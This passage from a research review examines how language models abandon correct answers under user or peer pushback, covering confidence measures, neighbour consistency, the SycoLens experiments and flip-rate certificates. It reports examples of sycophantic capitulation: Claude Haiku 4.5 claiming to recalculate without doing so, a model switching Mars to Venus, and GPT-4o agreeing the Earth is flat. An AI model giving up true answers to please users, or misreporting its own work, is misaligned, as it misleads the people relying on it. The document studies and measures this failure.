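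Kumaran and colleagues also compared each change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule requires. Opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have when the first answer was hidden, while supporting advice changed it 1.095 times as much. If Gemma's confidence in an answer is 0.8, opposing advice from an adviser with 70% accuracy should lower it by 0.17, to 0.63. A change 2.58 times as large would lower it to about 0.37, enough to flip the answer. The multiple at 70% accuracy may differ, because 2.58 is an average over several accuracy levels.

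When its first answer was visible, Gemma still gave opposing advice twice the weight it should have, once the researchers subtracted the confidence it gained from seeing that answer. That gain was also an error, since seeing its answer without any advice left Gemma's confidence 0.21 too high on average. The two errors largely cancelled when advice opposed a visible answer, leaving Gemma's confidence 0.09 too high, compared with 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden. So a flip rate that looks reasonable doesn't necessarily mean a model weighs objections correctly.

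The Bayesian calculation assumes that the adviser is equally accurate on every question. But according to Gemma's prompt, the adviser had been trained on the same data, so both models would probably be less accurate on the same cities. If an adviser with 70% accuracy overall is right only 55% of the time on the questions that are hard for Gemma, Gemma should keep an answer in which it has 0.6 confidence. An ideal model might therefore switch less often than calculated, which would make Gemma's overreaction larger.

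The question "Are you sure?" can be evidence that an answer is wrong, even though the user doesn't state an accuracy. If users ask it after 40% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones, it halves the odds that the answer is correct. The model's confidence should then fall from 0.6 to 0.43, or from 0.95 to only 0.90. If users ask it equally often after correct and wrong answers, it carries no information and shouldn't change the model's confidence.

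Tests of answer flipping usually count every switch away from a correct answer as an error, even when Bayes' rule would require the switch. To separate reasonable flips from overreaction, the tester has to state how reliable the source of the challenge is and check whether the model switches at the confidence level that this reliability implies.

### How often documents are right

The same reasoning applies to documents, but a search tool rarely states how accurate its documents are. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, consider cases in which a document and a model give different answers. The odds that the document is the one that is right depend on two terms:

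log odds = log(ρ_c ÷ ρ_m) + log likelihood ratio

Here ρ_c is the share of such conflicts in which the document is right, and ρ_m is the share in which the model is right. The likelihood ratio reflects evidence about the particular question, such as the model's confidence. Suppose documents are right in 60% of conflicts and the model in 20%, which gives odds of 3 to 1 for the document. Suppose also that high confidence is five times as common when the model is right as when the document is. If the model is highly confident, the odds for the document fall to 3 to 5, and the model should keep its answer. If documents are instead right in 90% of conflicts and the model in 5%, the odds start at 18 to 1. The same confidence lowers them only to 18 to 5, so the model should switch to the document's answer.

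No single confidence cutoff is right for every search tool. Pham Van and Tran tested existing methods by changing only the facts supplied with each question. They scored each method by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the supplied facts, or left the choice to the model, scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when the key fact was wrong. The best method therefore depends on how often the supplied facts are right.

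How much a model and a document disagree doesn't show which one to trust. The AdaCAD method gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's token probabilities. When the supplied facts were wrong, AdaCAD gave the document an average weight of 0.375 in Llama-3.1-8B if the model knew the correct answer and 0.367 if it didn't.

Evidence about the model's own knowledge was more useful. Pham Van and Tran used a form of self-consistency: before the model answered, they had it write down relevant facts in six separate runs and counted how many runs produced each fact. They then gave Qwen wrong facts for questions it had answered correctly on its own. Qwen still answered 8.2% correctly when it read the wrong facts with permission to use its own knowledge, and 67.0% when it also had its earlier notes. Many of its wrong answers without the notes therefore involved knowledge it could still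 produce.

Models in ClashEval often switched to the document's answer, which was usually a mistake because each question about doses, records, news and dates had ten altered values and only one correct one. Relying on documents in the same way would help in a tool whose documents are mostly right. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the ClashEval questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one.

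### Whether confidence causes the behaviour

Low confidence could predict flips without causing them. For example, hard questions might make a model both less confident and more likely to follow advice. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), tested whether confidence has a causal effect on a different behaviour, declining to answer.

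Researchers first recorded GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 four-option factual questions, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of them. It was about equally likely to answer or decline when its earlier confidence was 0.77, and each additional 0.1 of confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points.

The researchers also measured each question's difficulty by the share of 20 attempts that GPT-4o got right, with the options in different orders. This measure is similar to the repeated-recall measure of knowledge strength. On its own, difficulty was a much weaker predictor of declining to answer than confidence was, and it added little once confidence was accounted for (p = 0.053). If flips worked the same way, knowledge strength would affect them mainly through confidence. But declining to answer and giving in to a user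 may depend on different factors.

The researchers changed confidence directly using activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. The pattern was the average difference between Gemma 3 27B's activity on 25 questions it had answered confidently and its activity on 25 it had answered less confidently. On 500 other questions, adding the pattern lowered the share of questions Gemma declined to 7.0%, while subtracting it raised the share to 66.5%. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence from declining towards the real options, and about a quarter to a change in how confident Gemma had to be before it answered.

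This is strong evidence that something in the pattern controls whether Gemma answers, but it may not be confidence in the answer alone. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline, so the pattern could include a general tendency to answer. To test the effect on flips directly, researchers could build the pattern from questions with no option to decline, add it before an objection, and check whether Gemma kept its original answers more often than without it.

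### Stated confidence during persuasion

The evidence is less consistent when researchers ask models how confident they are. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave six models up to four persuasive messages in favour of a wrong answer and checked after each one whether the model had changed its answer. The yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge and medical research, but about a third concerned whether a text was hateful, which is a social judgment rather than a fact. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

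The table below includes only answers that were correct at first. The averages for flipped answers combine the published figures for each message, weighted by the number of flips.

| Model | Share that flipped | Starting confidence, flipped | Starting confidence, held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 4.17 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 83% | 4.31 | 4.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70% | 4.24 | 4.63 |
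| Mistral 7B | 60% | 4.71 | 4.91 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 91% | 4.30 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 3.99 | 2.85 |

In the first four models, answers that held had started with higher confidence than those that flipped, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the scale. In the other two, the answers that flipped had started with higher confidence. Qwen2.5-7B's held answers started at 2.85, while its flipped answers started between 3.59 and 4.01, depending on which message changed them.

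Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-7B maintains its answers in a fundamentally different way, but pooling three kinds of question could also produce the reversal. With confidence ratings and the basic persuasive messages, this model flipped on about 95% of the hate-speech questions but only 47% of the general-knowledge ones. If it also gave higher confidence ratings on the hate-speech questions, the flipped answers would have higher average confidence even if more confident answers flipped less often within each subject. Comparing flipped and held answers separately for each kind of question would test this.

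Asking the models to rate their confidence also changed how often they flipped. On average, it made them easier to persuade in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. But Mistral 7B kept its position on 4.7% of the medical questions under the basic messages and on 28.1% when it also had to rate its confidence. A flip rate measured with confidence ratings may therefore not apply to conversations without them.

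Confidence during the conversation sometimes predicted flips better than confidence at the start. In Llama 3.3-70B, confidence started at 4.55 both for answers that flipped after the fourth message and for answers that held. After one message, it had fallen to 4.25 for the answers that later flipped and risen to 4.66 for those that held. However, this comparison includes only 20 late flips, and across the six models 62% of all flips came right after the first message, before any drop in confidence could be measured.

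### Confidence signals that disagree

Another reason for the mixed results may be that stated confidence measures something different from token probability. Tran recorded both during the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, averaging the token probability over each answer, along with two other signals. One came from a probe, a simple classifier that Tran trained on the model's internal activity to recognise correct first answers and then left unchanged. The other was P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

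| Signal | Change after a request to answer again | Change after an objection with a wrong answer | Ranking score before the objection | Ranking score after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token probability | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The ranking score is the chance that a signal is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Asking Qwen to answer again lowered its stated confidence but raised its token probability. The objection barely changed token probability but sharply lowered P(True), mostly because P(True) dropped by 0.85 on answers that flipped from correct to wrong.

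Before the objection, stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating Qwen's correct answers from its wrong ones, while the three other signals did well. Huang and colleagues found their largest reversal in the same model, also using stated confidence. Their questions and rating scale were different, but a signal that poorly predicts whether an answer is right may also poorly predict whether the model will keep it. The exact pattern in the table is specific to Qwen2.5-7B, although Tran found disagreement between signals in four other models.

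None of these figures shows whether a signal measured before an objection predicts which answers will flip. Tran came closest to testing this. Before collecting the data, Tran registered the hypothesis that the probe would be better than stated confidence at predicting which answers were correct after misleading persuasion. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an uncertainty interval that included zero, so the result didn't confirm the hypothesis.

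## Correct answers that flip although the model is confident

A model can give the same correct answer in every sample and still change it under pressure. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then asked each question again after showing the model a plausible wrong answer that other AI systems had supposedly all given. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Self-consistency had been perfect for all 995 questions, so it could not predict which answers would flip.

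*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports a similar loss in a larger experiment. Each of 23 open-weight models first answered alone and then read that several peer models unanimously preferred a different answer. On average, the models abandoned 71.0% of their correct answers to free-form factual questions, but only 22.8% of those to multiple-choice questions. Most of the answers De Marez and colleagues overturned also concerned facts that the models recalled in nearly every attempt.

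### Neighbour consistency

Xu and colleagues argue that a model can memorise an isolated fact and repeat it reliably while knowing little else about its subject. To detect this, they also ask the model about closely related facts, or neighbours, and combine the results:

neighbour consistency = p(target) × [p(neighbour 1) × p(neighbour 2) × … × p(neighbour m)]^(1/m)

Each p is the share of correct answers to that question, from 30 samples for the target question and 10 for each neighbour. The exponent turns the product into a geometric mean, so that a fact with many neighbours doesn't automatically get a lower score. Suppose a model always answers the target question and seven of its eight neighbours correctly, but gets the eighth right in only 2 of 10 samples. The score is 0.2^(1/8), or about 0.82. If it never gets the eighth right, the score is zero, however well it does on the rest.

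The dataset contains 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbour questions on average. Some are yes-or-no questions about an attribute of the correct answer or something that follows from it. Others ask the model to pick the correct answer from three options based on a different attribute. Guessing would get a third to a half of the neighbour questions right, so the score is a noisy measure of what a model knows.

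One published case concerns the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii, which King Kamehameha IV and Queen Emma founded in 1859. The model named Emma as co-founder in every sample. But when the researchers asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii, it answered no. When they repeated the original question after an answer attributed to another participant, which correctly said that Queen Victoria reigned over the United Kingdom, the model named Victoria as the co-founder. Nobody had claimed that Victoria founded anything, so the model could not have been deferring to a false claim.

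For the main test, Xu and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every sample, ranked them by neighbour consistency, and compared the top and bottom 35%. The table shows the share of initial accuracy that each group lost when the prompt contained one misleading item, either from a peer or from a source such as a blog or journal.

| Model | Peer, high consistency | Peer, low consistency | Source, high consistency | Source, low consistency |
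| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

In every comparison, the low-consistency group lost about 1.5 to 2 times as much accuracy as the high-consistency group. Neighbour consistency therefore helps predict flips beyond what agreement between samples can show. But high consistency is still far from a guarantee that an answer won't flip, since Qwen3 lost more than a sixth of its accuracy even in the high-consistency group.

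The gap for the reasoning version of Qwen3 may also be wider than the table shows. Xu and colleagues calculated accuracy only over replies that named an answer, so they didn't count it as a loss when the model declined to answer, which it did more often in the low-consistency group.

### Why the pilot found a larger drop

The losses in the table are much smaller than the two-thirds loss in the pilot. One difference is that the pilot showed the model a unanimous group of wrong peers rather than a single misleading item. In a separate test with six peers, Xu and colleagues varied how many gave the wrong answer. With no wrong peers, Qwen3's accuracy was 98% in the high-consistency group and 97% in the low-consistency group, so asking again lowered accuracy very little. With six wrong peers, accuracy fell to 81% and 62%, respectively. Replacing one of the six with a peer who gave the correct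 answer raised accuracy substantially in both groups.

But the number of peers explains little of the gap. With a single misleading item from a peer, the two groups were already at about 82% and 71%. Six wrong peers lowered those figures by only about 1 and 9 points, and even the resulting 62% is nearly twice the pilot's 33.8%. The questions may account for some of the rest. If 250 questions are 35% of those Qwen3 always answered correctly in the main dataset, there were about 714 such questions, so the pilot's 995 must have included others. For the main dataset, the researchers rewrote questions that were ambiguous or whose answers change over time, and a model might well give up its answer to an ambiguous question more easily. They don't report pilot results for the rewritten questions, so the 33.8% is best read as the result for one set of questions and one prompt.

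### Popularity and training

Facts with high neighbour consistency were also better known. Xu and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rate each question's popularity from 1 to 10. The median was about 7 in the high-consistency group and about 4 in the low-consistency group, and the high-consistency questions were also easier. Neighbour consistency may therefore predict flips partly because it also measures knowledge strength. The researchers did not compare facts of equal popularity and difficulty, which they would need to do to find out whether neighbour consistency adds anything. Popularity is much easier to measure, since a rating takes one query, while neighbour consistency takes about eight verified questions and 80 samples for every fact.

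A training experiment gives more direct evidence that equally accurate answers can differ in stability. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had failed to answer. One version, trained on paraphrased questions and answers, got 92.4% right without interference but only 30.9% with it. Another version was trained further to give the same answers after passages of related or unrelated text. It got 93.0% right without interference and 60.6% with it.

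The two versions were almost equally accurate on the plain questions, so accuracy could not have predicted which would be more stable. However, the second version had extra training, which included keeping its answer whatever text came before the question. Its advantage may come from learning to ignore context rather than from knowing the facts more thoroughly.

### Unanimous answers in SycoLens

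Huang and Zhang used a replay method called SycoLens to measure pushback with matched controls. They applied it to eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 240 short moral vignettes. Before any pushback, they sampled each model's verdict on each vignette 21 times. A vignette is near the model's decision boundary if the samples split almost evenly, and far from it if all 21 agree.

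Pushback had much more effect near the boundary. When a fairly confident user took the opposite view, the effect was 39.7 percentage points larger on vignettes where at least 4 of the 21 samples disagreed with the rest than on those where none did. When the user said "I don't think your answer is right", it was 36.5 points larger. Both figures are averages over ten models and exclude GPT-6 Astra, which was added late. Nine of the ten models showed the increase. The exception was Claude Opus 5, whose answers did not shift at any level of uncertainty.

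Yet for the three models most affected by a user's opinion, 53% to 61% of the total effect came from vignettes on which all 21 samples had agreed. Both results can be true because a low flip rate over many items can produce as many flips as a high rate over few. For example, a model that flips on 10% of 200 items and 90% of 20 others has 20 flips in the first group and 18 in the second.

Claude Sonnet 5 shows this most clearly. The counts and contributions below follow from its published averages.

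| Samples that agreed, of 21 | Vignettes | Average effect | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 21 | about 212 | 17.5 points | 15.4 points |
| 18 to 20 | about 18 | about 83 points | 6.3 points |
| 17 or fewer | 10 | 91.7 points | 3.8 points |
| All vignettes | 240 | 25.5 points | 25.5 points |

Agreement between samples is a good predictor of which answers are most likely to change. When one to three samples differed from the rest, Sonnet 5 changed its answer almost every time. But restricting the test to unanimous answers would lower the average effect only from 25.5 to 17.5 points, because nearly nine tenths of the answers in the set are already unanimous.

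In one of the unanimous cases, a narrator pours water on an open wound to remove bacteria. Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 samples and again in the control. When the user then wrote, "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong", the model judged the action wrong. Huang and Zhang don't treat the vignettes' consensus labels as the truth, so SycoLens counts this as a changed verdict rather than an error.

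### SycoLens problems with a known answer

Six of the models attempted the arithmetic problems in SycoLens, which have known answers. In each problem, a short program repeatedly updates two counters, and the question is whether one of them ends above or below a given number. A change of answer can therefore be right or wrong, and the models differed in which kind they made.

When a fairly confident user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 51.1 points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a correct one. When the user said "I don't think your answer is right", the difference was 65.2 points. Most of the effect of the user's opinion came from replies in which the model wrote out a new calculation (29.7 points, compared with 2.2 from replies without one). When the user claimed to be certain, the model recalculated less often and more often switched without showing any work, though it still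 switched mostly to correct answers.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, mostly deferred to the user. In one conversation it correctly chose "smaller" than 93.5, although it gave the final value as 93 when the true value was 87. When the user disagreed, the model said it would recalculate but showed no calculation, gave a new value of 94, and switched to "larger".

Near their decision boundaries, the same pushback moved GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash more than 60 points less on arithmetic than on moral vignettes. A model's flip rate on moral judgements is therefore a poor estimate of its flip rate on other kinds of question, and its flip rate on recalled facts could differ from both.

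The arithmetic results can't show how often confident answers flip, because each model had at most four problems on which all its first answers agreed. SycoLens's evidence about unanimous answers comes entirely from the moral vignettes. The best evidence on recalled facts comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested much smaller models.

### Certainty and centrality

High certainty might fail to protect an answer because protection depends on the belief's centrality, meaning how many other beliefs would have to change if it turned out to be false. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) distinguish centrality from certainty in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* A person may be completely sure what they ate for breakfast, but little else depends on it. Their belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is both certain and central, because all counting and measurement rely on it. Sokol et al. argue that people usually keep their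 central beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them.

They tested five propositions: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, which they consider the least central. In long scripted conversations, a user appealed to friendship, argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything, and exploited whatever the model had conceded, but never offered evidence against the proposition. Eight models available in October 2025 all gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Eight newer ones from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, often withstood the appeals to friendship but eventually gave way to the arguments about knowledge.

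A fact counted as giving way if a model endorsed the false statement or suspended judgement in at least one of five runs. The results therefore show that these facts can give way, but not how often they do. They also can't show whether centrality matters, because the experiment didn't compare these facts with equally certain but less central ones. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the propositions for their importance to people and did not measure how central they were in the models.

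Neighbour consistency is related to centrality but doesn't measure it. A model might answer every question about Queen Emma correctly, which would give the fact that she founded the hospital a high score, even though almost nothing else would have to change if someone else had founded it. To measure centrality, a tester would have to make the model accept a false answer and count how many of its other answers changed.

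Much milder pressure can sometimes make a model abandon a correct answer about a well-known fact. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) includes a conversation in which Claude 4.5 correctly identified Mars as the Red Planet. When the user replied that most people disagreed and asked if it was sure, the model switched to Venus. The researchers chose this conversation to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

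### How much agreement between samples can establish

Confident flips may occur because the models were less confident than they seemed. If a model gives its usual answer with probability p, the chance that n samples all contain it is pⁿ. An answer with a probability of 0.87 will appear in all 21 samples about 5% of the time, so 21 agreeing samples are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a 13% probability of a different answer. The table extends this to larger samples. Its last column assumes that a single wrong answer has all the remaining probability.

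| Agreeing samples | Probability of another answer that is still possible | Smallest compatible truth margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 13% | 1.9 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| 299 | 1% | 4.6 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 6.9 |

A push of 5 would overturn an answer with a margin of 4.6 but not one with a margin of 6.9. All 30 samples will agree 74% of the time for the first answer and 97% of the time for the second, so self-consistency often cannot distinguish such answers, even though the difference in their margins could affect which ones flip.

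Sampling temperature makes this worse. Xu and colleagues sampled at 0.7, which makes the most probable answer more likely to be chosen than at the standard temperature of 1. If a one-token answer has only one alternative, a probability of 0.90 at temperature 1 becomes 0.96 at 0.7, and the answer would pass the test of 30 correct samples 28% of the time.

Still, hidden uncertainty can explain only a small part of Sonnet 5's changes on unanimous vignettes. An average effect of 17.5 points over 212 vignettes is equivalent to about 37 complete reversals. Among verdicts with a 13% chance of dissent, about 19 should show at least one dissenting sample for every one that shows 21 agreeing samples. Only about 28 vignettes had any dissent, so the unanimous ones probably include at most one or two such verdicts. If the chance of dissent was 5%, the same reasoning gives at most about 14. Most of the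 reversals must therefore have involved verdicts that Sonnet 5 would have given more than 95% of the time.

Token probabilities avoid the sampling problem, but they also fail to separate stable answers from unstable ones when the pressure is strong enough. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that initial confidence barely predicted which answers would flip, with a median ranking score of only 0.62. Between 52% and 70% of answers with an initial probability above 0.99 still flipped. Stated confidence is also unreliable. De Marez and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-4 switched answers despite a stated confidence of 98.9%.

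### When the push exceeds nearly every margin

The threshold account predicts those flips above 0.99 if the push is very large. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, the correct answers started with an average probability of 0.90 and the suggested wrong answers with 0.06. Pressure raised the wrong answers' average by 0.79 to 0.85, leaving at most 0.15 for the correct ones. For an answer with these average values, the margin falls from 2.7 to −1.7 or lower, so the push is at least 4.4. A push that large would overturn any correct answer with a probability below about 0.988 against a single rival.

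A model could have good reason to shift its confidence sharply toward a unanimous group's answer. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, and six peers answer it independently, each with a 70% chance of being right. If all six give the same answer, the odds in its favour increase by a factor of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁶, or about 161, which is enough to overturn an answer that a model holds with 0.99 confidence. However, language models trained on similar text make similar mistakes, so agreement among six of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent peers. If all six repeat one model's answer, the factor is only 2.3.

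This kind of weighing doesn't seem to be the main reason for the size of the push. The flips at confidence above 0.99 occurred when the prompt contained the wrong answer without a speaker, and repeating the answer's text had much the same effect as adding more speakers. Text without a source gives a model little reason to revise a near-certain answer. The losses in the table of Xu and colleagues' results are also hard to justify, because they followed a single misleading item. One peer who is right 70% of the time should overturn only answers held with less than 0.7 confidence, and a model would almost never give such an answer in all 30 samples.

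Confidence can therefore fail to predict flips under very strong pressure but still help predict them under moderate pressure. This may be why neighbour consistency separated Qwen3's more stable answers from its less stable ones after one misleading item. However, it also did so with six wrong peers, when the high-consistency group lost 17 points and the low-consistency group lost 35.

### Compliance without a change of view

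A model might also repeat a user's false claim while still treating its original answer as true, meaning it would give the correct answer if the question were asked in a way that didn't invite agreement. Some research assumes this. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) takes a model's answer to a science question without social pressure as its true belief. If the model then switches to match a user who claims to have a PhD, the researchers label the new answer a lie. This gives them useful examples for studying dishonesty, but it doesn't test whether the model still treats its first answer as true after the pressure.

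Models sometimes fail to use knowledge that they can produce on request. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models that could identify a claim as false when asked to verify it often failed to dispute the same claim when a user mentioned it while seeking information. They disputed claims less often when the user attributed them to a textbook than to a friend. Verification and information seeking were tested in separate prompts, so the results show that the models have the knowledge but not how they respond when a user objects to their answer.

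Xu and colleagues also gave models a second turn to reconsider. This reduced Qwen3's loss after one misleading item from 28.8% to 16.0% in the low-consistency group and from 17.6% to 9.6% in the high-consistency group. The model could recover many of the correct answers although the misleading text was still present. Asking models to reason before answering was less reliable. For Qwen2.5, it increased the low-consistency loss from 25.7% to 31.6%.

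The sharp fall in P(True) that Tran measured in Qwen2.5-7B supports the same conclusion, because it suggests that the model could often identify its new answer as false when asked directly.

Evidence from inside models is harder to interpret. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used the internal activity of reasoning models to predict the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the user's wrong answer after each sentence of reasoning. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the predictor explained 74% of the variation in this difference. The paper suggests that giving in to a user probably involves suppressing the correct answer, which would mean that the model still represents it somewhere. But the difference measures the model's current preference between the two answers, which would change in the same way if the model had no lasting view to suppress.

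A model's own explanation doesn't settle the matter either. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, models asked to justify their flips usually gave reasons related to the question and did not mention the inserted text that had caused the change. Sokol and colleagues told models not to accept claims hypothetically and excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they acknowledge that a model could still have been playing along without saying so. In one conversation, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat and then described a Sun circling above a flat surface. The change of view may have spread to related answers, or the model may have been telling a story to please the user.

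Compliance could explain a large push, because the push measures how far the model's preferred answer moves, not why it moves. Neighbour questions could help show whether the model has changed its view. If a model has switched from Stockholm to Helsinki, the tester can ask, in the same conversation, which country hosted the 1912 Olympics. An answer of "Sweden" would suggest that the model had adopted the user's city without revising what it knew about the Games. "Finland" would be harder to interpret, because a model that was only complying might also give that answer.

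## Certificates that report flip rates separately by knowledge strength

When a model gives in to an objection, the user gets a false answer whether the model has changed its view or is only complying. A certificate can bound how often this happens without determining which is the case. For example, an invented certificate might read: "With 95% confidence, version 3.1 of this model, at temperature 1, flips on at most 5% of the PopQA questions it first answers correctly, when the user replies with one of four listed objections chosen at random."

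Each part of that statement affects what the 5% means. The population has to be a list or a procedure from which a tester can draw questions at random, and "questions about films" is neither. The statement must define the challenges just as precisely. If two objections each flip 5% of correct answers, between 5% and 10% of the answers will flip under at least one of them, so the bound for a randomly chosen objection can be half the bound for whichever objection is worse on each question. The 95% means that if the issuer repeated the whole test with new random questions, no more than 5% of the resulting certificates would state a bound below the true rate. The statement covers only the named version and settings.

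A certificate should bound the raw flip rate, without subtracting the flip rate of a matched control, because a user who receives a wrong answer is no better off if the answer would have changed anyway.

### From truthfulness standards to statistical certificates

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed certification bodies to assess whether AI systems are robustly truthful, and adjudication bodies to rule on individual statements that someone challenged. They suggested that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators would check whether a statement is true, so they would not need to establish what the system believes. Evans and colleagues thought industry or governments could run such a scheme and that minimum standards could rise over time, but warned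 that political interests might capture it.

The negligence standard gives a reason to treat well-known and obscure facts separately. If a model outputs Paris in every sample and then agrees that the capital of France is Lyon, it had enough information to detect the error. It may not have enough to detect a wrong birthplace for a minor footballer if it can barely recall the right one.

*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) later introduced a method for producing statistical certificates, first called QuaCer-C and now LLMCert-C. The method starts from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations. For each certificate on general knowledge, the program fixes a starting entity, picks a random path of relations leading away from it, and turns the path into a multiple-choice question about the entity at the end. It also randomly chooses among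 alternative names for the entities and relations. The prompt includes text about every entity on the path, sometimes shuffled and mixed with distracting passages.

The program draws 250 such prompts independently and counts the correct answers. From that count it calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true probability of a correct answer at least 95% of the time, whatever that probability is. GPT-4o's average interval over 50 starting entities was 0.80 to 0.89 without distracting passages and 0.62 to 0.74 with them.

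These certificates mostly measure reading comprehension, because the prompt supplies the information needed for the answer. The peer-reviewed version is titled *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026). Chaudhary and colleagues also favoured well-connected starting entities, those with many links or dense surroundings, so that there would be too many possible prompts to list. An average over all 50 entities doesn't show how results vary with how well the model knows each one.

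The results show why "model version" has to be specific. Storing the three-billion-parameter Llama model's weights at four-bit precision lowered its average interval on medical questions from 0.80–0.89 to 0.73–0.83. A provider could make that kind of change to save money without renaming the model.

*Lumos* (2025) is a language for writing specifications like these. One of its examples certifies answers about which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another. The example samples drugs from a medical knowledge graph without sorting them by how well known they are.

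Neither LLMCert-C nor the drug certificate reports flip rates or divides its results by knowledge strength. Both are research methods, and it is unclear whether any certification scheme in force reports results by knowledge strength.

### Why a pooled rate can mislead

Suppose a model flips on 2% of its correct answers about well-known facts and 30% of those about rare facts. If a share w of its correct answers concerns rare facts, the pooled flip rate is

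pooled rate = (1 − w) × 2% + w × 30%

| Share of correct answers about rare facts | Pooled flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 7.6% |
| 40% | 13.2% |
| 100% | 30.0% |

An issuer whose test has 20% rare facts could truthfully publish a flip rate of 7.6%. A local history archive whose visitors ask about obscure people might have 40% rare facts, and would see a flip rate of 13.2%. If the certificate gives the two rates separately, the archive can work this out before it adopts the model. The pooled rate alone isn't enough, because a model that flips on 7.6% of both kinds of fact would have the same pooled rate, and the archive would see no increase.

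The archive also needs the model's initial accuracy in each stratum, because w is a share of correct answers and the archive knows only the mix of questions its visitors ask. If 40% of the questions concern rare facts, and the model gets 90% of the well-known ones and 50% of the rare ones right, rare facts make up 27% of its correct answers. The pooled flip rate is then 9.6% rather than 13.2%, because the model got many of the rare questions wrong before anyone objected.

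If the archive's mix of questions is completely unknown, 30%, the worst stratum's bound, is the lowest figure guaranteed to cover the pooled flip rate. The pooled rate is a weighted average of the rates in the two strata, so it can't exceed the larger of their bounds. This holds only if the questions within each stratum resemble the ones tested. For example, a stratum called "rare" could contain questions about minor towns in the test and medieval clergy in the archive.

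The mix can change a published figure a lot. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, asked three language models to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, and had an automatic checker compare each statement with Wikipedia. They split each class into three tiers (head, torso and tail) that each receive a third of the class's page views. Only 81 of the 40,914 rivers with an English page are in the head.

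For GPT-5, the checker found support for 74% of statements about head rivers, 63% for torso rivers and 50% for tail rivers. Head, torso and tail rivers make up 8%, 20% and 72% of the set, which gives the published average of 55%. If people asked about rivers in proportion to page views, each tier would count for a third and the average would be 62%. If the tester drew rivers at random from Wikipedia, nearly all would probably be in the tail, and the average would be close to 50%. These figures measure accuracy, but a pooled flip rate would depend on the mix of tiers in the same way.

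### How many questions a bound requires

If a model's true flip rate is r, it will get through n independent questions without a flip with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a clean result has to be unlikely for a model at exactly 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 questions that the model first answers correctly, with no flips among them. If the model answers only 30% of the rare-fact questions in the population correctly, the tester has to ask about 1,000 to get 299 correct first answers.

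Certifying several strata takes more questions than certifying one, both because each stratum needs its own questions and because the chances of error can add up. If five bounds each have 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 25%. To make all five hold together with 95% confidence, the issuer can allow each a 1% chance of error. The condition then becomes 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which takes 459 questions per stratum, or 2,295 in total.

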